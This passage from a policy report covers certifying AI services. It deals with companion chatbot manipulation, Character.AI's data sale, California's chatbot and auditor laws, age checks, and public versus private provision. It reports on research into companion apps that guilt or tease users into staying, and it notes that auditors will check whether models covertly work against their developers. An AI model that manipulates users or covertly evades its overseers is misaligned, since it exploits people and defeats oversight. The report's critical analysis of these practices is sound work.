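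A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale of Character.AI user data. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026). Character.AI had promised users in that policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

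The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered more than $32 million. It had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it to open the bidding. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

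In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the platform and that the data will move with it so that users can keep their characters and histories. Many users probably want that, but it doesn't justify releasing the buyer from the promises users relied on when they wrote their messages. The company also says that no under-18 accounts will transfer. That protects only the children it knows about, and a child who entered a false birthday may count as an adult.

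A bankruptcy sale can add protections for customers' data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' DNA data in 2025, the winning bidders agreed to new limits on its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

### How a companion service profits from attachment

Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). An app with advertising can show more ads to people who stay longer, and a subscription app loses fewer customers if they use it every day. Either way, the company earns more by prolonging conversations, whether or not they benefit the user.

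Attachment also makes it hard for users to leave. Someone who has spent months telling a character about their life can't take that character to a rival app, and deleting the account may feel like losing a friend. The company also accumulates their conversations, which are an asset it can sell. The $32 million bid also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, so it doesn't measure what the chats alone are worth.

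The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One app, Flourish, used none, so the tactics are a design choice.

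The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective increased engagement after a goodbye to as much as 14 times the level after a neutral reply. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The multiple is probably so large because few people continue after a neutral reply. Brief experiments also can't show whether the tactics cause lasting harm. Some tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, which gives companies a commercial reason for restraint, but only if users notice the tactics.

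The evidence on loneliness is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the benefit recurred over a week of use.

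A certificate based on these findings should test what the company does to keep people talking. It should not treat long use as proof of exploitation, because two hours a day might comfort one person but be hard for another to give up.

### Five tests for an exploitative service

A group of attorneys general has told AI companies that manipulating users to increase retention is a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's autonomy, according to the Iowa Attorney General. The group also wanted companies to keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to raise revenue, as California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* reports. These are sensible principles, but a certifier needs something it can count. It could use tests like these:

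| Harm | What to measure | How often | How a provider might game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation at logout | Share of goodbyes that meet with guilt, a teasing hint or a plea to stay | Monthly, and after each model change | Behave well towards test accounts, or send the plea as a notification an hour later |
| Undisclosed advertising | Product mentions to accounts that reveal a need and to accounts that don't; payments from brands | Every three months | Take payment through another company, or promote its own products |
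| Data sale | Where data goes, and whether deletion requests work | Yearly, and before any change of owner | Call the sale a licence, or sell the whole company |
| Pricing that targets dependence | Prices and offers shown to heavy users and to light users | Every three months | Keep one list price but give discounts only to light users |
| Poor crisis response | Share of crisis messages that get a suitable reply, and number of false alarms | Before each release, then monthly | Train on known test phrases, or answer every sad message with a hotline number |

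For the logout test, the certifier could open ordinary-looking accounts, talk with popular characters and say goodbye 1,000 times. If 1% of an app's replies to goodbyes were manipulative, the certifier would expect to find about ten. With only 50 goodbyes, it would probably find none and pass the app. It should also compare the results with a random sample of real goodbyes from the company's records. A large difference would suggest that the company was treating the test accounts differently.

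Testing prices also requires matched accounts. Two test users could sign up on the same day with the same type of phone. One would chat for ten minutes a day, and the other would chat for three hours and mention having no friends. If only the second user has to pay to stop a character forgetting them, the company is charging for dependence. The certifier would also need the company's records of its pricing experiments, because a few test accounts could easily miss an offer shown to one user in a hundred.

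In the crisis test, some messages should come after hundreds of others, since a chatbot that responds well at the start of a conversation may respond badly after weeks of role play. Some messages should be indirect, like the question about tall bridges that a researcher put to therapy chatbots. Clinicians would judge the replies, and the certifier would reword the messages each time.

The sale of user data is the hardest harm to prevent by testing, because a company can keep its promise not to sell for years and break it only when it runs out of money. A certifier could require a contract that binds any later owner to the same limits and gives users time to delete their data before a transfer. A bankruptcy court might still override the contract, but users would have a stronger claim than a privacy policy gives them.

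A good result on one test should not make up for a bad one on another. Honest advertising, for example, does not protect a suicidal user from a dangerous reply.

### The Forum's certificate for public-interest AI

The Forum on Information and Democracy has designed an organisation that could run such tests. Its 2024 proposal, modelled on the Fairtrade label, calls for self-assessment followed by outside certification. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which certifies news organisations, already uses the same two steps and has 130 criteria.

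After certification, auditors would check that the provider still complied, and members of the public could report problems. Penalties would range from a warning to loss of the label. Providers would pay both the certifier and the nonprofit that owned the scheme. To keep the industry from weakening the criteria, the Forum would give AI companies at most an advisory role or a board seat without veto power.

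This structure would suit companion chatbots, but the criteria would not. Two of them, a real choice to opt out of tracking and personalisation and access for independent researchers, would help expose misuse of data. But the Forum left out safety and risk management to keep the scheme narrow, so a companion chatbot could earn the label without having its crisis response tested. None of the minimum criteria for AI systems mentions pricing or manipulation at logout. A chatbot company might also struggle to show that its product had a public-interest purpose, even if it treated its customers well.

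Certification would be voluntary, and the companies most in need of inspection would have the least reason to apply. The Forum concedes that Fairtrade is still something of a niche product and that only 5% of the world's forests are certified. It hopes governments will favour certified AI when they buy it, but they buy few companion apps. App stores would have more influence than governments if they required a certificate or displayed test results beside the download button.

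### Age tiers in California

California has required some protections by law, with extra ones for minors. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users and, from 2027, report on it every year, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect*. For users they knew were minors, operators also had to give a break reminder every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

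An early draft of California's companion chatbot law would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required outside audits, according to the California Legislature, but the final law did neither. The law's extra duties toward minors applied only when a company knew a user was a minor, which gave companies a reason not to find out.

A second law, SB 1119, signed in September 2026, removes that incentive. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide. From 2027 an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the definition is wide enough to include some general-purpose chatbots.

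Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from age 16.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most an hour, and total use at most two hours a day.

Parents can also block access completely for children under 16. A child's daily limit equals the average time Character.AI's users spend on the service.

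Operators must take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest in a child or asking for money to keep the relationship going. They may not sell children's data or use what a child reveals about themselves in a chat to target advertising. These rules cover most of the harms in the table above, but almost all the rules protect only users under 18. A company that excludes minors, as Character.AI says it does from open-ended chat, must check ages and explain how it does so, but its chatbot can still plead with lonely adults not to log off.

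National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that existing services need a first independent audit by January 2029, then one every two years and before any change that increases the risk to children. Two years is a long interval for products whose models may change every few months. Operators must send the attorney general a summary and publish a shorter one, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from this requirement until 2032. Character.AI, which estimated its total assets at $50 million to $100 million, would probably have qualified for the exemption.

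### Certifying the age check

Age tiers depend on reliable age checks. For apps, California relies mainly on a signal from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age when someone sets up the account. The app receives only an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over). This reveals little about the user, but a child who gives a false age at set-up may pass as an adult in every app. For websites, the state's proposed rules would reject self-declared ages and allow face scans, identity documents or cryptographic proofs.

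New York goes further and certifies the age check itself. Its SAFE for Kids Act, which covers addictive social media feeds, not chatbots, takes effect on 25 January 2027. Every age check a platform offers must meet an accuracy minimum, and at least one must meet a stricter "total accuracy minimum". The Age Check Certification Scheme, an outside testing body, has announced the first eight companies to qualify, according to Biometric Update's *New York age assurance certifications signal shift from rules to results*. Seven of them submitted systems that estimate age from a face, and five of those systems met the stricter minimum.

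An age check is much easier to certify than a companion chatbot, because each test has a right answer. The tester can recruit people whose ages it has confirmed and count how often the check gets them wrong. The tester has no comparable way to confirm whether a conversation was kind or manipulative, so human judges have to decide, and they will sometimes disagree.

Even an accurate age check lets some children through. If 2.1 million minors tried to enter and the check wrongly passed 5% of them (an invented rate), 105,000 would get in. A certificate for the check doesn't cover the service behind it or show whether a child used a parent's face to pass. The adult tier needs its own protections, partly because some of its users will be children.

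### Privacy, adult choice and false comfort

Age checks can create the kind of data that Character.AI's creditors now hope to profit from. An adult who uploads a passport to a companion app links their legal identity to their private conversations, and the company may fail before it can keep its promises about that data. This is a strong objection to identity checks run by the chatbot company, but a much weaker one to an age bracket supplied by the phone or a cryptographic proof that the user is an adult. Certifiers of age checks should test whether the vendor deletes its scans as well as whether it estimates ages accurately.

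Adults may also resent protection they did not ask for. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), written for business groups about an earlier draft, objected that the children's bill seemed to create duties towards adults. The final law still affects adults when an operator chooses not to determine ages, because every user then gets the two-hour limit until the operator knows that they are not a child.

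Adults should be free to talk to a chatbot all evening, and even to choose a jealous character who begs them to stay. Certification can allow this by testing the default settings and letting adults turn such behaviour on. It should not allow a company to use the character's pleas to sell a subscription, because a user who chose the story did not agree to have it used as a sales technique.

False comfort is harder to prevent. A parent who sees a seal may stop checking what a child is doing, and seals in other industries have sometimes misled the people who relied on them. The Forum prefers a simple pass or fail because users can recognise it quickly, but a single mark could suggest that a companion is good for people, which research has not yet shown. A less misleading label would give the date and a few results, such as "3 of 1,000 goodbyes were manipulative", and would disappear from the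 app as soon as the certifier suspended it.

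## Public, nonprofit and for-profit providers

Tests like those for companion chatbots can catch a company that exploits its users. Choosing a provider that gains less by exploiting users can also protect them. Governments, nonprofits and companies can all offer AI services, and they differ mainly in who controls the service and who keeps the money it makes.

### Why buyers might trust a nonprofit

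The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the best-known explanation of nonprofits in 1980. A nonprofit can make a surplus but can't pay it out to owners. This rule, called the nondistribution constraint, reduces what managers gain by cheating customers, so nonprofits suit services whose quality buyers can't judge. The theory is known as contract failure, because a contract does little to protect buyers who can't tell whether the seller has kept it.

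Users often can't easily judge the quality of AI advice. Suppose someone with three overdue loans asks an AI adviser whether to combine them into one. If the adviser recommends a lender that pays its provider a commission, the borrower may never learn that a better loan was available. A for-profit provider can pass the commission on to its shareholders, but a nonprofit would have to keep it within the organisation, so its managers have less reason to take it.

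Nonprofit managers may still have some reason to cheat, such as higher salaries or a bigger organisation to run. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating, and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. A nonprofit adviser would also probably run on a company's model, since advanced models are expensive to train and a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares. The ban on distributing profits does not apply to that company, which could raise its prices or change the model without asking the nonprofit.

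### When private owners cut too much

Hansmann's theory concerns buyers who can't judge quality. A government that pays for a service may be able to judge it and still be unable to write it into a contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model this problem with two equations:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B is the service's benefit to society, C is its running cost, and B₀ and C₀ are their starting values. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which adds β(i), net of the improvement's cost.

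The owner decides on anything the contract leaves out. A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving, c(e). It has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for both cost cuts and improvements, and gets half of the net gain, or less if the government could carry out the idea with somebody else.

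Suppose a city offers its residents an AI adviser on welfare benefits. Suppose also that each idea takes $50,000 of effort to develop, and that the city could use half of any employee's idea without that employee.

| Idea | Net gain to society, before effort | Contractor's reward | Employee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a cheaper model, which saves $100,000 but costs residents $80,000 in worse advice | $20,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
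| Improve answers on difficult cases | $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The contractor would develop both ideas, because each reward exceeds $50,000. Society would lose $30,000 on the cheaper model but gain $70,000 on the better answers, a net gain of $40,000. The employee would develop neither idea. If the answers could not be improved, the contractor would still switch to the cheaper model, and the city would do better to run the adviser itself.

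Hart and colleagues favour private firms for rubbish collection, where cutting costs does little harm, and for making weapons, because innovation matters and a government can write performance tests into the contract. They lean towards public prisons because a private contractor could save money by hiring less qualified guards. Corruption in awarding contracts strengthens the case for public provision, while patronage inside the government weakens it.

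They find health care harder to settle. Innovation is valuable, but cost-cutting can destroy valuable quality, and patients often can't tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money. An AI adviser raises much the same problem. The city can specify how fast the adviser answers, but would struggle to specify that it should notice when a resident who asks about rent could also claim a carer's allowance.

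With better tests, a certifier could measure how often the adviser misses a benefit, and the city could set a limit on that rate in the contract. This is a good economic argument for certification, but a contractor could still save money by skimping on anything the certifier doesn't measure.

### What happened in certified nursing homes

American nursing homes are a useful test of these theories. Residents are often too ill to compare homes, the government pays most of the bills, and homes must meet the same federal standards whoever owns them. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) explains that a home must comply with health and safety rules to be paid by Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, or Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Inspectors arrive unannounced and also investigate complaints.

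Even so, about 28% of nursing homes in 2026 had at least one serious failing that had harmed a resident or put residents in immediate jeopardy. Federal law requires an inspection at least every 15 months, but 13% of homes had gone longer without a routine one. KFF also found immediate jeopardy in 27% of homes with low staffing, compared with 10% of those with high staffing.

Staffing differs by owner. Miller, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*, used payroll records from 2018 and 2019:

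| Owner | Homes | Registered nurse hours per resident per day | Total nursing hours per resident per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 7,034 | 0.54 | 3.62 |
| Nonprofit | 1,718 | 0.73 | 4.03 |
| Government | 758 | 0.54 | 3.69 |

A resident of a nonprofit home got about 25 more minutes of nursing a day than a resident of a for-profit one. These are simple averages, so some of the gap may reflect differences in location or in residents' needs. Staffing also rose with Medicaid payments, from 3.43 hours in homes paid $175 a day or less to 4.19 in those paid at least $300. After adjusting for other differences, Miller and colleagues found that higher payments went with more staff whoever owned the home.

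Results for residents also favour nonprofits. LTCCC, a group that campaigns for better long-term care, counts about a quarter of American nursing homes as "problem facilities", mostly because they have the lowest federal rating. For-profit homes make up 72.7% of all homes but 86.0% of these, which means that about 29% of for-profit homes are problem facilities, compared with 13% of the rest. An Australian study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, found that in cities and nearby regions, residents of for-profit homes had a 13–17% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit homes. In those nearby regions, residents of government homes had a 20% higher risk than those in nonprofit homes, so public ownership is not enough to make a service good.

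None of these comparisons can rule out that different owners attract different residents. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem better by studying what happened when private equity firms bought nursing homes. These firms buy businesses largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes.

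Gupta and colleagues compared each home before and after its purchase, allowing for changes in the local market. But the homes began admitting healthier patients after they were sold, which hid some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used the distance between patients and the homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so some went to a private equity home mainly because it was close, not because of their health.

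By this method, private equity ownership raised deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11%. About one in six patients died in that period, so an 11% increase is roughly 18 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Without the correction for patients' health, the estimated increase was about 2%.

The likely causes fit the theory of Hart and colleagues. Nursing assistants, who give most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours, while interest payments more than tripled. One firm, Carlyle, bought the chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and sold its buildings for $6.1 billion four years later. The homes then had to pay rent, and the chain entered bankruptcy in 2018.

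This is strong evidence that an owner's incentives can affect whether patients live, but it isn't evidence for nonprofits, because the study compared private equity firms only with other for-profit owners. The effects also varied, and some patients benefited slightly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully account for how the firms chose which homes to buy.

Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, reached a more favourable conclusion about staffing. Private equity owners increased spending on nurses by $2.08 per patient per day in nursing homes that faced many competitors. In homes with few competitors, they hired more registered nurses but paid for them by cutting other nursing staff.

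Private equity homes also responded more strongly when the government began publishing star ratings in December 2008. They increased their registered nurses, who counted heavily in the ratings, and cut licensed practical nurses, who counted no more than cheaper assistants. These results measure staffing, not survival, so they don't contradict the deaths that Gupta and colleagues found. *Care or Profit?*, a review of 12 studies by Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), linked private equity to more failings, hospital admissions and deaths, though some aspects of care improved.

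An AI certifier could learn from both sets of findings. Publishing grades gives a for-profit provider more reason to improve than a simple pass does, but the provider will concentrate on whatever earns the grade. The certifier should therefore change some of its tests without notice and measure what happens to users. It should also reassess a service when its owner changes, because a buyer with large debts could keep the AI adviser's name and written policies but replace the staff who check its answers with a cheaper automatic filter.

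### Apertus, Public AI and public computing

Apertus may be the nearest thing to a publicly provided language model. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They publish its weights, training data and code, so outsiders can inspect how they made it. CSCS (2026) describes the long-term aim as an open alternative to commercial models.

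Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* reports that its training text covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and that 40% of it was not in English. A company has little commercial reason to serve Romansh speakers, so this is a good use of public money.

Apertus is competitive with top open models of the same size, according to its developers' website (the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*), but that is a much lower standard than the frontier. Some early users called it unusable. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that version 1.5 narrowed the gap in July 2026 but still had weaknesses on important tasks, and that version 2.0 is due in 2027. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, says the team never meant it to rival ChatGPT.

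People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but Lavrovsky knew of only about 70 outside deployments. One is in the canton of Ticino, which uses the model to translate official documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that a local company, Artificialy, adapted the smaller version for the canton. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages. Apertus suits this work well because the task is narrow, privacy matters, and staff can compare a translation with the original.

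Most people need a finished service rather than model weights. Public AI, a nonprofit project, offers hosted access to Apertus outside Switzerland, while the telecoms company Swisscom offers it to Swiss businesses. Another organisation, Current AI, built a chatbot called Alpha Chat on Apertus in seven weeks. Petersen writes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL neither runs the chatbot nor manages its users' data. A user who trusts the Swiss universities still has to decide whether to trust Current AI, and a certificate for Apertus would not settle that.

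A government can also pay for computing and leave others to build the models. The United States planned a pilot, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), to give researchers computing power, data, models and training. With these, a university could audit a company's AI debt adviser or adapt an open model to a neglected language. But a person in debt would benefit only if somebody turned the research into a service.

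### The case for a public option

A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private ones, such as the US Postal Service, which competes with FedEx. Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance* summarises an argument by legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. They think a few firms dominate, or will soon dominate, critical parts of the AI industry, and that public cloud computing and public data would increase competition and widen access.

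Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*, propose that the government also build general-purpose models, through a federal agency that would train them on public-domain, licensed or volunteered data and offer them to everyone at a reasonable price. Private companies could still compete, but they would have to match the public service on price, quality and ethics. Sanders and colleagues point to ride-hailing, where investors subsidised Uber and Lyft until the two had squeezed out competitors and could raise prices.

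Cost is an obvious objection. Sanders and colleagues suggested an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. That budget is small for the US government, but their estimate dates from early 2024, when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to its security subsidies alone. An agency with the proposed budget would probably not stay at the frontier of AI.

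A public service might not need to train its own model. It could host an open-weight model instead, so the government would pay for computers and staff but not for training. An AI debt adviser a few months behind the frontier would still be useful. But many governments would hesitate to build public services on the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese.

State control of information is a more serious objection. A government that runs an AI adviser can influence what people learn about that government. It might make the adviser vague about how to appeal against a benefits decision, or let officials search the conversations of people who criticise them. Sanders and colleagues concede that politics can shift alarmingly, and say that public AI must be in the hands of democratic institutions that act in good faith, but stating that requirement does not ensure that it is met.

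Apertus suggests a partial answer because anyone can download it. A charity or newspaper can run its own copy, compare the answers with those of an official service, and keep its users' questions away from the state. But publishing the model doesn't reveal what instructions or filters an official service adds, so a public adviser should publish those too. The adviser should also have a board that ministers can't dismiss at will, and private and nonprofit alternatives should stay legal and easy to reach.

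### Combining the three

A government could combine all three kinds of provider. It could offer a basic public adviser for common questions, help nonprofits pay for stronger private models, and buy specialised services from certified companies. Each part would make up for a weakness in another, but only if the government sets the right terms.

Subsidised access already exists on a small scale. Under Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), heads of laboratories at accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes can get standard subscriptions free and premium ones for $15 a month. A laboratory with the maximum of 25 premium subscriptions would pay $4,500 a year. Companies are not eligible, so a start-up working on a neglected disease would pay full price while a rich university would not. Legal form is easy to check but only roughly indicates who needs help or serves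 the public.

Anthropic's offer covers an initial 10,000 scientists for 12 months, after which the subscription renews at the price at that time. Anthropic alone decides who is eligible, and it can close the offer at any time. The discount does not cover access through a customer's own software, so a nonprofit couldn't use it to run an adviser for the public. For that, the nonprofit would need a contract lasting several years that limits price rises and lets it move users' records to another supplier. Without those terms, cheap access could make nonprofits dependent on one company, much as cheap rides made passengers dependent.

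Purchasing rules give governments more power over companies. The average American nursing home gets about 75% of its revenue from the government, so the threat to stop payment is powerful, but it is hard to carry out because residents would have to move. A city that buys an AI adviser can avoid this problem if it keeps a second certified supplier ready and requires records in a form that both suppliers can use.

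The price a city pays matters as much as the certificate it requires. Medicaid covered only 83–86% of the cost of its nursing home residents' care in 2019, according to two analyses cited by Miller and colleagues, and homes that were paid less had fewer staff. If a city requires a certified adviser and then accepts the lowest bid, the winner will look for savings in areas the certificate doesn't cover. The city could instead set a fair price and let certified companies compete on results, such as the share of residents who receive every benefit they are due. It should also pay for small nonprofits' assessments, since large companies can afford them more easily.

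### Which provider for which use

For low-risk work, such as drafting letters or summarising news, for-profit companies are usually good enough. Users can tell whether a letter is well written and switch providers if it isn't. A basic public service is still worth having for people who can't pay and for languages that companies neglect. Neither kind of provider needs much more than a self-declaration about data and advertising.

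Users may never discover that advice on debt, benefits or health was bad, so a nonprofit or an independent public body is the better default provider, especially for people with few alternatives. A for-profit company can still be the right choice if it offers a much better service, but it should have to pass outside tests of its results and of whether it exploits users, based on the measures set out for companion chatbots. A nonprofit should face the same tests, even though it has no owners who could pocket the savings from bad advice.

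Ownership offers much less protection against misuse. A hacking model stolen from a charity is just as dangerous as one stolen from a company. Public money should not pay for an open release of such a model. Most nonprofits cannot afford the vetting, security and monitoring needed to host one, but they could hire an approved firm to use it for them.

Hart and colleagues would let private firms design weapons but keep the armed forces public, because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, whereas with a private army it might have to wait for a clear breach of contract. This distinction is useful for the most dangerous AI models. Private companies could develop a model that can attack power grids, but the law could let a public authority stop its use before anyone caused harm. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed why that power also needs published criteria and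 a quick appeal to someone outside the authority.

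## Who checks the certifiers

A test by an outside body protects people only if the tester is competent and free to report what it finds. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 will require firms to register before they sell certain AI audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise. According to Mondaq, no other American state had regulated who may audit AI.

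### Registered auditors and designated ones

AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits, which examine whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. For example, a large AI developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and any firm it hires to check that it does so will have to be on a public register. To register, the firm lists the laws it audits against, its services and any certificates or accreditations it holds, and supplies a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. Customers will be able to use the register to identify an auditor, but not to judge the quality of its work.

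The definition also leaves out tests unrelated to compliance, so an unregistered firm could probably sell certificates stating that an AI tutor improves pupils' marks.

Registered auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or employment tie is likely to affect their judgement. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. They may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that an earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months afterwards. The summary of the final law has no such rule, so an auditor can give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there once the audit ends.

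Each audit report must contain:

- the audit's scope, objectives and limitations
- the results, with supporting documents
- remedies for any faults the auditor found
- a description of whether the company followed its own safety standards
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law.

The auditor gives this report to the audited company and keeps the records for at least ten years. The public register describes auditors but doesn't include their findings, so a hospital that wants a report must ask the company for it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can remove an offender from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet some of the requirements by following their own profession's rules.

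Auditors face closer scrutiny when they seek IVO status. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant describes its qualifications and proposed tests. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at "reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity, among other failures.

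In ISO/IEC's terms, the agency is something like an accreditation body, because it examines the assessor and not the product. How well it does this will depend on criteria it has not yet written. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the bill required no minimum experience, no recognised accreditation and no independent validation of an applicant's methods. Its members would benefit from fewer audits, and it prefers that companies assess their own risks. But the criticism is fair, because customers and courts will give weight to the state's approval even if the auditor is mediocre.

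### When the rules start

On 18 September the governor brought some of the deadlines forward. Summaries disagree about the register's deadline, and Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. The December date is correct, because the May deadline in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) is for the IVO criteria, and the order's only deadline for AB 1405 is in December.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
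|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered firms | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order speeds up the agency's work but doesn't change when the ban takes effect. For 13 months, registration will be optional for firms.

Running the register will also cost money. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors an annual fee.

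### What an audit is worth in court

Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, but SB 813 gives them a small incentive to get one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if its product was certified when the injury happened, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The legislature was right to drop this presumption, because a developer could have bought its legal protection from a certifier it chose itself.

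The remaining clause is vague because it refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to what the auditor found. A company might cite its audit as a sign of care, while the injured person might cite a fault that the same audit found and the company ignored. The Business Software Alliance objected that nobody has clear responsibility for deciding which standards count, and that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as a defence. The lack of clear responsibility is a real defect in the law. The pressure to buy audits matters less if the audits are thorough, since a company that buys one for fear of a lawsuit still gets a proper inspection. If they are not thorough, the clause encourages companies to buy the cheapest audit a court will accept.

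### Outside audits beyond California's two laws

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Virginia has opted for only a study, and Connecticut for only a pilot. In Congress, the Frontier Act would add testing requirements to federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Under an accord signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they have until the end of the year to do so. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

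OpenAI has already chosen four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a nonprofit, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, because it will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

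These organisations can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than outsiders usually see. But OpenAI selected them and provides access according to what each evaluation needs. An evaluator that embarrasses the company could lose its next invitation. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators. The pressure comes from the need for access as well as from fees, so nonprofits can face it too.

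California may change this arrangement. In November its Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended mandatory standards and ongoing independent testing for developers of the most advanced models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. AI companies would still pay for the audits, but the agency asks the state to consider assigning the auditors itself. A surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service.

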